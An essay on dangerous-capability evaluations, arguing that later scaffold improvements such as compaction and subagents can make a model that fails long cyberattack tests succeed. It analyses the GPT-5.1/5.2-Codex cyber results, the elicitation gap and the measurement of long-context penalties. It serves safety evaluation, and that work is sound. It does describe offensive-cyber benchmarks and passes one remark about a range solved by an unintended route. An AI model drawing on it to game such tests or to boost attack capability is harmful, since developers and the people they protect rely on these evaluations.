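# Bounding what an AI model can do when better context management may arrive after the test

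## Full-run tests, context limits and capability bounds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network. AI developers and government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), run these tests before a model is released. If the model fails, the developer may cite the failure as evidence that the release is safe. That inference is fairly direct for a short task. It is less direct for a task that would take a skilled person many hours, because the task produces more text than the model can use well at one time, and the software around the model has to choose what the model sees. That software can improve after the test even if the model doesn't change. Failure on a long task therefore supports a limit on what the model can do only if someone has worked out how much such improvements could help.

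### How an agent fills its context window

Long tests use agents, which are language models run in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it, and the model reads the result and acts again. This software, called the scaffold or harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and decides what the model sees. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the simplest scaffold resends the entire history at every step, with the latest thought, action and result added at the end. Most agents work this way, according to *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on training models to manage their own history.

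The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than words. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, lists one million tokens for the current models and 200,000 for older ones. Instructions, tool definitions, tool results and everything the model writes, including its reasoning, take up space in the window. A directory listing uses very few tokens, but a long log file can use tens of thousands, and an agent attacking a network may open many such files.

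What happens at the context limit depends on the scaffold. If it sends too much text, Anthropic's servers return an error, and if the model hits the limit while writing, the output stops there. A scaffold that doesn't handle these cases loses the run. A scaffold can instead drop the oldest text to make room, but *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that this deletion is silent and that later decisions may have depended on the deleted text. For example, a password found in the first hour could easily be lost this way.

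Models usually start to lose accuracy before their context window is full. This effect, known as context rot, worsens as the input grows, even when every relevant fact is still in it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites published accuracy drops of between 14% and 85%. A larger window delays the crash that comes when the window fills, but it doesn't stop accuracy from falling as the input grows.

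Context management is everything a scaffold does to choose what is in the context window. The lightest of the four methods is clearing, which deletes old tool results according to a rule.

Compaction replaces a run's history with a shorter version, usually a summary that the model writes, so that the run can continue. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the example of a coding agent that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs in its summary, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently.

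External memory means notes or files outside the context window that the agent can write and read back. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a directory for such files, which persist between sessions.

A subagent is a separate model call or loop that handles one part of the task in its own context and returns a short result. It has no access to the main agent's context, so the main agent must pass on any information it needs, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) stresses.

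Each method can lose something that matters later. In one run that Chen and colleagues examined, an agent had three candidates for a first name that fitted a set of clues. The summary left out the correct one, and the agent never went back to it. Such omissions made up roughly 90% of the compaction failures in their workloads. The run shows no sign of the error, because every later step follows sensibly from the faulty summary.

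### Why an inability argument needs an upper bound

An inability argument is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the least demanding attacks that would do unacceptable harm, picks test tasks to represent them, and sets a score that would signal danger. If the model stays below that score, the developer infers that it could not give an attacker meaningful help.

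The inference fails if the evaluators got less out of the model than an attacker would. Goemans and colleagues therefore include a separate claim that this did not happen. They expect evaluators to account for sophisticated attackers by trying better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until returns diminish. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what later effort could get out of it.

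Success in a test proves that the model can do at least that task, but failure shows only that it did not succeed with a particular scaffold, set of prompts and budget. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The safety argument needs an upper bound, a figure that the true success rate is argued not to exceed, under stated assumptions and at a stated confidence.

Researchers disagree about whether evaluations can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) counts the inability to do so among the fundamental limits of current evaluation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. It argues that if a team of testers has more people and more skill than the attackers it represents,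 its best result should bound theirs. The deployment must stay fixed for this to work, since no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community and everything it will invent. Better context management is the sort of thing that community invents. This strengthens the case that current evaluations can't establish upper bounds on their own, and any such bound will need an explicit assumption about future scaffolds.

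Later improvements in context management matter more the closer the model came to succeeding in the test. AISI considers the inability template a good argument for systems of low enough capability, but holds that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. A better summary would do little for a model that fails the opening step of an attack, but it might let a model that loses track after completing most of the steps finish the rest.

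### Full runs, stage trials and the long-context penalty

A full run is one attempt at the whole task, with the history building up. A stage trial is an attempt at one stage of the task, started from a prepared state with a fresh context. To test the sixth stage of a network attack, for example, evaluators would set up the network as if the first five stages had succeeded. They would then give the agent a hand-off note listing what has been done, what is known and what remains.

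The long-context penalty is the drop in an agent's success rate at a stage when it reaches that stage in a full run instead of starting it from a fresh context. If an agent passes a stage in 80% of stage trials and in 65% of the full runs that reach it, the penalty at that stage is 15 percentage points.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the algebra that connects stages to whole tasks. Write $q_i$ for the chance of passing stage $i$ in a stage trial, and $r_i$ for the chance of passing it in a full run that has already passed every earlier stage. If the task needs all $n$ stages in a set order, then

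$$P_{\text{full run}} = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n, \qquad P_{\text{predicted}} = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n .$$

The penalty at stage $i$ is $q_i - r_i$. The success rates multiply across stages, so a modest penalty at each stage becomes a large one over the whole task. The table assumes eight stages with the same success rate at each.

| Success rate at each stage | Success rate over eight stages |
|---|---|
| 95% | 66% |
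| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 65% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

At 80% per stage the agent completes the task 17% of the time, and at 65% it does so 3% of the time. An evaluator could easily conclude that the 3% agent cannot do the task, because five full runs would produce no successes 85% of the time. If poor summaries caused the 15-point difference per stage, fixing them later would make the same model more than five times as likely to succeed.

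The table also helps avoid the opposite mistake of treating a low full-run score as evidence of a long-context penalty. Even with no penalty, an agent's success rate falls from 80% for one stage to 17% for all eight, because it has eight chances to fail. Detecting a penalty requires comparing the full-run score with stage trials. Peng and colleagues' main complaint is that long-task benchmarks tend to report the decline without explaining it.

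Penalties as large as 15 points are plausible. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in one code base. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Some of that 22-point drop must come from faulty code the agents had left themselves, which no summary would repair, so the drop suggests that the penalty could be large but does not measure how much context management lowers scores.

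### What can change after the test

A model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are fixed at the time of the test, but the scaffold can change afterward. This is the central difficulty in using full runs to argue that a model is unable to do a task, because a penalty caused by the scaffold can disappear later, while one caused by the model or the task may stay.

A full-run test can record the same failure for different reasons. An agent might find a password in stage two, then fail in stage seven because it no longer has the password. The summary may have left it out, in which case a better instruction to the summariser could rescue the run. Or the model may never have recognised that the password mattered, and would have left it out of any note it wrote. In other tasks, stage seven needs hundreds of details from earlier stages, too many for any short note.

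Context rot makes the sorting even harder. The weakness is in the model's weights, but a scaffold can avoid the long inputs that expose it by splitting the work among subagents with short contexts. A failure caused by the model may therefore disappear when the scaffold improves.

Standard evaluation practice does not settle the matter. ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, wrote guidelines that divide failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. A bug that cuts off the task instructions is "spurious", and the evaluator repairs it and runs the task again. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to remove it on practice tasks and, if that does not work, lets it count in the final test. Among its examples of real failures ARC Evals lists the difficulty, on long tasks, of compressing all the necessary information into the context window. It also says that an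 insufficiently sophisticated scaffold can cause real failures. An evaluator can thus follow the guidelines faithfully and still count against the model a failure that next year's scaffold would remove. (ARC Evals presents the guidelines as informed guesses, which it had not tested by experiment.)

Scaffolds keep changing after models are released. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that writes the summary on the company's servers, and OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a similar one that programmers can turn on with a single setting. Anthropic offers compaction for models as old as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its newer, on-demand form has a version label dated September. A developer that keeps the weights on its servers can repeat the evaluation as scaffolds improve, as Redwood Research recommends. Published weights cannot be recalled, so Goemans and colleagues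 ask for more foresight in the safety case for an open model.

### Scaffold, tokens and training

People often describe a later gain as "better elicitation" without saying what changed. Three different things might have.

A new scaffold on the same weights changes what information the model has in its context and when. For example, it might replace a crude summary with a careful one, add a notes file, or hand stages of the task to subagents. An upper bound on the tested model's capabilities has to allow for such changes.

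The token budget limits the total number of tokens a run can use, so a larger budget allows a longer run. The context window limits how much the model can read in one call. If the budget includes input tokens, the history counts again at every step, so an agent carrying 100,000 tokens of history uses ten million in a hundred steps. A larger budget can make a big difference. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

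Further training changes the weights. A developer can train a model to write better notes or manage its own history, as in *MEMENTO*. This may be called context management, but it produces a different model from the one tested, so a bound on the old weights does not cover the new model.

In practice, larger token budgets and better context management tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens on their five main benchmarks, compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average. Every run had compaction available, so the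 experiment cannot show how large the gain would have been without it. AISI's estimates of how long a cyber task models can complete have the same limitation. AISI says that its cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold together understate what the models can do. Subagents make the effects even harder to separate, because they repeat information across several contexts and may use more tokens in total.

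To isolate the scaffold's effect, an evaluator has to hold the weights and total token budget constant and change only the context management. An attacker will use every improvement available, though some attackers have access to fewer than others. ARC Evals observes that strong protection against theft of the weights removes the worry about outsiders fine-tuning the model, but that clever prompting and tooling remain hard to bound for any widely used model.

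## What happened when a cyber evaluation left out compaction

In November 2025, OpenAI and Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for cyber risks, each tested the same OpenAI model's skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI let the model use compaction throughout and found a large improvement over earlier models. Irregular did not make full use of compaction and found no improvement. Other differences between the tests could explain part of the disagreement.

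### Two tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is meant for long programming jobs. It compacts its history automatically, as many times as a task requires. OpenAI reports in its launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), that it has seen the model work on single tasks for more than 24 hours.

Before releasing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had to decide whether the model reached "High" cyber capability, the level at which the company applies extra safeguards. A model would qualify if it could automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI allowed up to ten context windows in its tests because cyber tasks involve trying many approaches and the resulting logs quickly fill a window. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety document published with the model, lists better handling of long tasks among the main causes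 of the model's higher cyber scores and attributes that improvement to compaction.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice system. GPT-5 had scored 27% three months earlier. OpenAI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must complete an attack of several steps. Four of the ranges have results for both models and for GPT-5.1, which came between them. GPT-5 passed none of the four, GPT-5.1 passed one, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, partly because it was not consistent enough at finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

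Irregular had access to the scaffolding needed for several context windows, but little time to experiment with it. The model's average success rate was 37% on simulated network attacks, 41% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 43% on evading defences. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17 easy, 11 medium and 1 hard. In total, the new model solved 26 of the 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

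Irregular cited the unsolved hard challenges as a reason to expect that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. This is an inability argument, and OpenAI weakened it in the same passage by noting that fuller use of compaction could have produced higher scores. Neither company estimated how much higher the scores could have been, so the result did not give an upper bound. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was below High and recommended that OpenAI keep making sure outside testers adequately elicit its models' capabilities.

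Compaction is a natural explanation for the disagreement, but the two teams also used different challenges and scored them differently. Irregular reported average success rates, while OpenAI's capture-the-flag score counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This method can make a modest improvement look very large. If all the challenges were equally hard and OpenAI scored both models this way, 27% would correspond to a success rate of about 3% per attempt, and 76% to about 11%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but a gain of that size could easily go unnoticed in an average over single attempts.

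The system card does include one test of the same model with compaction on. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, repeated every task set-up in which at least one run had passed 100,000 tokens. Performance rose slightly overall but fell in some settings. OpenAI gives no figures, and the tasks weren't cyberattacks. METR, working mostly with software tasks, saw no gain from compaction over its own scaffold. A large effect in Irregular's test would therefore have to come from something particular to cyber tasks, such as the long logs that OpenAI mentions.

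### GPT-5.2-Codex with automatic compaction

A month later Irregular tested the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with automatic compaction, very high reasoning effort, and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. A turn is one pass through the agent's loop. The results, from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), appear below next to the November figures and a later repeat.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, repeated in 2026 |
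|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 37% | 79% | 68% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 41% | 80% | 75% |
| Evading defences | 43% | 49% | 52% |
| Set-up | Compaction not fully used | Automatic compaction, up to 1,000 turns | Irregular's own scaffold |

Two of the three success rates roughly doubled between November and December, even though Irregular had dropped the easy challenges, which should have lowered the averages. The third rose by six points. The 40-point jumps don't isolate the effect of compaction, because Irregular changed the model, the selection of challenges and the scaffold all at once. OpenAI gives no turn limit for the November test, so the budgets may have differed as well.

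OpenAI's own tests help a little in explaining the jump in Irregular's results, because OpenAI used compaction with both models. The newer model did slightly better on capture-the-flag challenges and web vulnerabilities but slightly worse on the cyber ranges, passing 8 of 11 (72.7%) where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9 (81.8%). If the new weights were far more capable, these tests should have shown a clear improvement too. The close results make it more likely that much of the jump came from how Irregular ran its second test.

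The range results are also a reason not to expect too much from compaction. OpenAI presented GPT-5.2-Codex as better at long work because of improved compaction, but it passed one fewer range. That is a small difference, though. A model passes a range if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time, and two sets of 16 attempts by that model would give different results about half the time. One of the newer model's passes also came by a route that the designers had not intended.

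The repeat in the last column comes from the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular ran GPT-5.2-Codex again for comparison, in its own scaffold, and OpenAI reports a success rate on network attacks 11 points below the December figure. Irregular tested a model with the same name both times, so a gap of about ten points between two of its reports may be weak evidence of a difference between models. The jump of about 40 points after November is too large to dismiss for that reason.

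The same card shows how hard it is to compare models. GPT-5.2-Thinking, the general-purpose version of GPT-5.2, matched or beat both Codex models in all three of Irregular's categories and solved the network challenges every time. On OpenAI's enlarged set of 15 ranges, it came last of four models with 7 passes, while GPT-5.3-Codex came first with 12. The two sets of tasks rank the same models so differently that you can't tell from a change in score between models what the scaffold contributed.

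Models failed some tasks even with compaction. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan a multi-stage operation, keep to constraints and recover when it has misunderstood the situation. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex solved any of its challenges. In its main tests, Irregular compacted GPT-5.3-Codex's history every 100,000 tokens and restarted the agent whenever it gave up early, and success rates ranged from 53% to 86%.

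Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a separate set of hard challenges on which leading models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 and roughly 60% by late autumn. The firm attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and changes in scaffolding. It says models still lose track of important facts as the context window fills, which is one of the remaining obstacles to realistic attacks, but it is wary of treating such limits as stable. That is a good reason to include a margin in any safety argument that relies on them.

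### Larger budgets with compaction on

AISI and Irregular then studied long runs directly and published the results in March 2026. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI gave the models a compaction tool, and Irregular did something similar. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

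Compaction matters to this result because a run without it may never get that far. Suppose the scaffold resends the whole history at every step, each step adds $s$ tokens, and the context window holds $W$ tokens. The window fills after $W/s$ steps, and the history averages $W/2$ tokens over those steps, so the total number of tokens used by then is about

$$T \approx \frac{W}{s} \cdot \frac{W}{2} = \frac{W^2}{2s}.$$

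With a window of 200,000 tokens and 2,000 new tokens per step, the run ends after 100 steps and about 10 million tokens, so the agent would never reach a budget of 50 million. Under these assumptions, the late successes needed both the larger budget and some way of shortening the history, so it makes no sense to divide the 8% between them. With a window of one million tokens, the agent could use about 250 million tokens before the window filled, although context rot would probably set in well before then.

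Older models gained less from the larger budgets. Since all the models used the same type of scaffold, AISI takes this as a sign that the ability to use a long run depends on the model, though it cannot say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. If AISI is right, an evaluator who measures the benefit of compaction on last year's model can't assume that a new one will gain only as much.

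McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Their criterion was lenient, counting a model as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By contrast, on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. Cyber tasks may reward long runs more because an agent can try many approaches and quickly find out whether each one worked.

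In the joint study, AISI writes that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens "might reach" 30% at 50 million. AISI used these figures to illustrate why budgets matter for risk thresholds and did not measure them, so an evaluator should not use the 25-point difference as an estimate of the elicitation gap. AISI later measured how the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability changes with the budget. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes of human working time at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. This result measures the effect of a larger budget and doesn't isolate the effect of compaction.

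A single long run is affordable. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's cost up to $20 for most hard challenges and close to $100 for a few. The total grows quickly with many tasks and repeats, but a developer preparing a major release could pay for it. The stated constraint in Irregular's November test was time.

### A skill that OpenAI partly trained into the model

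OpenAI describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows. The scaffold decides when to compact, but training has also changed the model's weights to help it continue from a shortened history. Its improvement over GPT-5 therefore reflects changes to both the scaffold and the model, so an evaluator cannot tell from it how much GPT-5 itself would have gained from compaction added after its release.

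The training also makes it riskier to leave compaction out of a test, because a model trained to rely on compaction may lose more performance without it than a model that never had it. Irregular's November result could therefore understate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's capabilities by more than a similar test would understate GPT-5's, which would help explain why the newer model looked no better.

The coding results in the launch post also reflect several changes at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 4 to 14 points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex on three benchmarks, but OpenAI ran the new model at extra-high reasoning effort and the old one at high. Compaction, training and longer reasoning may each have contributed.

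A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. Irregular could run GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its 41 challenges with and without compaction, at the same token budget and reasoning effort, then do the same with GPT-5. Comparing the two models' gains from compaction would suggest how much of the benefit depends on training. Researchers have compared compaction methods in controlled experiments on other kinds of task, but neither OpenAI nor Irregular reported such a comparison for these cyber challenges.

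## Measuring the long-context penalty and finding its causes

Evaluators can run the comparison missing from those cyber tests at any stage of a long task. They save the state of a full run partway through, then continue from that point many times, changing only the text in the context window. The differences in success rate show how large the long-context penalty is and what causes it, and therefore how much a better scaffold could remove.

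### The matched comparison

Suppose an agent has just finished stage five of a simulated network attack. The evaluators save the agent's history and the whole environment, including files, databases, running programs and open logins. They then restore the saved copy repeatedly, and each time the agent attempts stage six with one of four versions of the context window. Weights, tools, instructions, token budget and step limit stay the same. The success rates in the table are hypothetical.

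| Version | What the agent sees before stage six | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | A hand-off note | 80% |
| Padded | The same note, plus unrelated text as long as the real history | 74% |
| Cleaned | The real history with its mistakes corrected, at the same length | 70% |
| Natural | The real history, unchanged | 65% |

Writing $S$ for the success rate with each version, the penalty splits into three parts:

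$$S_{\text{fresh}} - S_{\text{natural}} = (S_{\text{fresh}} - S_{\text{padded}}) + (S_{\text{padded}} - S_{\text{cleaned}}) + (S_{\text{cleaned}} - S_{\text{natural}})$$

In the example, the agent's 15-point loss has three parts. Length accounts for 6 points, because the padded version adds only text unrelated to the task. The agent loses another 4 points when a correct history of the same length replaces the unrelated text, which would mean that old but correct material distracts it more than random text does. The remaining 5 points come from seeing its own mistakes.

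The middle figure can also be negative, because the note may lack useful information from the history. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent whose success rate rose by 1.1 to 2.8 points each time its developers showed it more of its history. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports the opposite for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 47% of tasks with the raw record of earlier tasks and 63% without it. The results probably differ because the phone agent's history covered the task it was doing rather than earlier ones.

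The comparison depends on how accurate the restored copies are. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by running a fixed script from five restored copies and from the live original. All six runs had to end in the same state, and on the main benchmark they did in all 200 test cases. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) took another useful precaution by fixing every prompt before the evaluation and recording a digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody could adjust the wording after seeing results.

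Padding has to be neutral as well as long. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) inserts records of unrelated web tasks between two dependent parts of a task, bringing the context to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. Realistic filler like this can contain false clues. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), 1,200 tokens of inert filler lowered accuracy only from 100% to 96%, but an earlier filler that introduced a new item name lowered it to 75–80%. An evaluator using the earlier filler would have attributed the drop to length when the misleading name caused it.

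Without a length control, evaluators can make the opposite mistake and attribute a gain to the history's changed content when it came from the shorter length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced a chatbot's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the content of the old replies was lowering scores in these chats. The chats were short compared with an agent's history, though, so length had little chance to matter.

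Cleaning a history is the hardest of the edits to get right, because a mistake may have changed the environment too. Pakhomov and colleagues saved 319 situations in which an agent filling in a plan had entered a wrong value. When they added a note naming the error and giving the correct value, the models that took over got 66% of the remaining entries right, against 51% with an uninformative note. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The plan still contained the wrong value, and the history now gave no reason to fix it. (Most continuations used up their 24 steps, so a longer limit might have changed the gap.)

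The same pattern appeared in a set of simulated everyday apps. A message reporting that a database change had succeeded cut whole-task success from 45% to 28% when the change was missing from the database, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there. An evaluator should therefore clean from the history only mistakes that left no trace in the environment, such as failed commands and abandoned guesses. For any other mistake, the evaluator has to correct the environment as well as the history, so the result measures the combined effect of both changes.

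### Runs that reach a late stage

Comparing stage trials with full runs that happened to reach the same stage, instead of using the saved copies, can hide a long-context penalty, because the runs that get that far are more likely to be on easy versions of the task. Suppose half the versions are easy, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Then 73% of the easy runs and 12.5% of the hard ones pass the first three stages, so about 85% of the runs that reach stage four are easy. The runs that reach stage four pass it 84% of the time, while stage trials on an even mix pass it 70% of the time. Full runs look 14 points better even though the history has no effect in this example, so a real penalty of 14 points would cancel the difference and go unnoticed.

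The same mix also makes predictions for the whole task inaccurate. Raising the average stage success rate of 70% to the fourth power gives 24%, but the true success rate over four stages is 36%, because runs on the easy versions tend to pass all four stages. Comparing the fresh and natural versions from the same saved copy avoids the first problem. To avoid the second, an evaluator also needs separate results for each version of the task.

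*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a final score can mislead about where runs fail. In its main security task, an agent has to find a generated value on a small network, complete 2, 8 or 20 further actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. Checkpoints in the task showed that the agent had seen the value in only 6 runs, and 5 of those succeeded. Nine of the ten failures were therefore not memory failures, though the final score alone could suggest they were, because the agent never saw the value it was supposed to remember.

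Many of the failing agents had tried to log in to one service when they should have been browsing others. Shao and colleagues tested whether this mistake explained the failures by adding either a hint about which services were which or an uninformative message of the same length to 92 new versions of the task. Among the 87 usable pairs, the hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 66% to 95%.

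The data also allow a check on selection. If the runs that found the value unaided were unusually good, the extra runs that found it only because of the hint should have finished the task less often. Yet 86 of 88 runs with the hint finished the task after finding the value, compared with 63 of 65 with no message and 56 of 57 with the uninformative one. Selection probably mattered little here. Evaluators could use hints in the same way to check other tasks.

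The pattern didn't carry over to a newer model. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint lowered the share of runs that found the value from 99% to 79%, and only 36% of the runs that found it finished, compared with 98% for the older model. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. They kept the limits from the older model's test, including 1,024 tokens per response, so the scaffold may be partly responsible. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a diagnosis made on one model holds for a newer one.

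Prepared states cause a different problem because evaluators who set up stage six by hand usually produce a tidy network, as if every earlier step had gone to plan. An agent that got there by itself may have locked an account, left a service half configured or saved a wrong password. Running fresh-context trials from both kinds of state separates the effect of this untidiness from the effect of the history. If the agent in the earlier example passes stage six 86% of the time from the prepared state, then 6 points of the total 21-point gap come from the untidy environment and 15 from the history. Fresh-context trials on the agents' own code would likewise separate the two effects in ChainSWE's 22-point drop.

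### LOCA-bench

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) reports the steepest decline on a task with a fixed meaning. It uses 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and entering them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the environment grew, with more courses, announcements and emails. The paper measures the environment's size as the number of tokens an agent would need to read to see everything relevant, which ranged from 8,000 to 256,000. Each model attempted five versions of every task, or 75 runs per size, and a script checked whether the final result was correct. The scaffold was a simple loop whose only context management was cutting the oldest text when the window overflowed.

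| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Claude's fall from 96.0% to 14.7% overstates the effect of context rot. Its window held 200,000 tokens, but its runs already averaged 433,000 at the 128K setting, so the scaffold was discarding more than half of what the model had read and written. GPT-5.2 is a cleaner case because its runs at that setting averaged 141,000 tokens, well under its 400,000-token window. Its score still fell by 33 points.

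A larger environment also gives the agent more to do. With twenty courses, it has more exams to look up and more chances to get one wrong, even if the instructions are identical. LOCA-bench therefore combines the effects of length and step count. Some failures do suggest that length matters. One agent searching a shop's catalogue stopped after finding no match in the first 100 products, although there were more than 200. Another found a vibration reading of 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Zeng and colleagues rarely saw such failures when the context was short.

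They then tested several kinds of context management at the 128K size. Besides clearing, compaction and memory, they tested context awareness, which shows the model how much of its context window is left, and programmatic tool calling, which lets the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result.

| Method at 128K | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
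|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% | 34.0% |
| Clearing tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% | – |
| Clearing old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% | – |
| Context awareness | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% | – |
| Memory tool | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% | – |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% | 40.0% |

Claude scored 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of programmatic tool calling. Running Claude in Anthropic's agent software, which adds compaction and subagents, lowered its score to 26.7%. The model often started subagents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to redo the work itself.

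The best method for each model recovered between a fifth and a third of the points the model lost between 8K and 128K. GPT-5.2 lost 33 points and recovered 11, while Claude lost 62 and recovered 15. The problems these methods can fix therefore don't explain most of the decline, though Zeng and colleagues tried the methods one at a time, and a combination might do better. Each figure comes from 75 runs, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

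The weak results for compaction are less informative than they seem, because many of the Gemini and GPT-5.2 runs probably never triggered it. The scaffold compacted their history only after 200,000 tokens, and without any context management their runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively. Programmatic tool calling works from the start of a run, and it also reduces the number of steps, since a few lines of code can go through every page of a catalogue. Its larger gain may come as much from taking fewer steps as from the shorter context.

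### Length and the model's own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a deliberately easy task to separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. Every turn gives it one of the words, and it adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

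Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones.

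Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The scaffold removed their reasoning from previous turns, which may have helped. Leading agents now reason before they act, so past mistakes may harm their performance less than older results suggest, though one model family on one arithmetic task is weak evidence for that. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they had no comparison run to confirm this.

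Seeing a mistake can also help an agent. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 57% of later ones, and from 76% when the later error was of the same type. A scaffold that deletes all evidence of failure might therefore lead the agent to retry an approach it had already ruled out. In the matched comparison, the cleaned version could then do worse than the natural one, and an evaluator should report a negative figure if that happens.

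### Values the agent has to carry

An agent often has to keep a value, such as a count or the latest version of a list, correct from step to step. Sinha and colleagues found that their models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately, but had trouble mainly with maintaining a running total.

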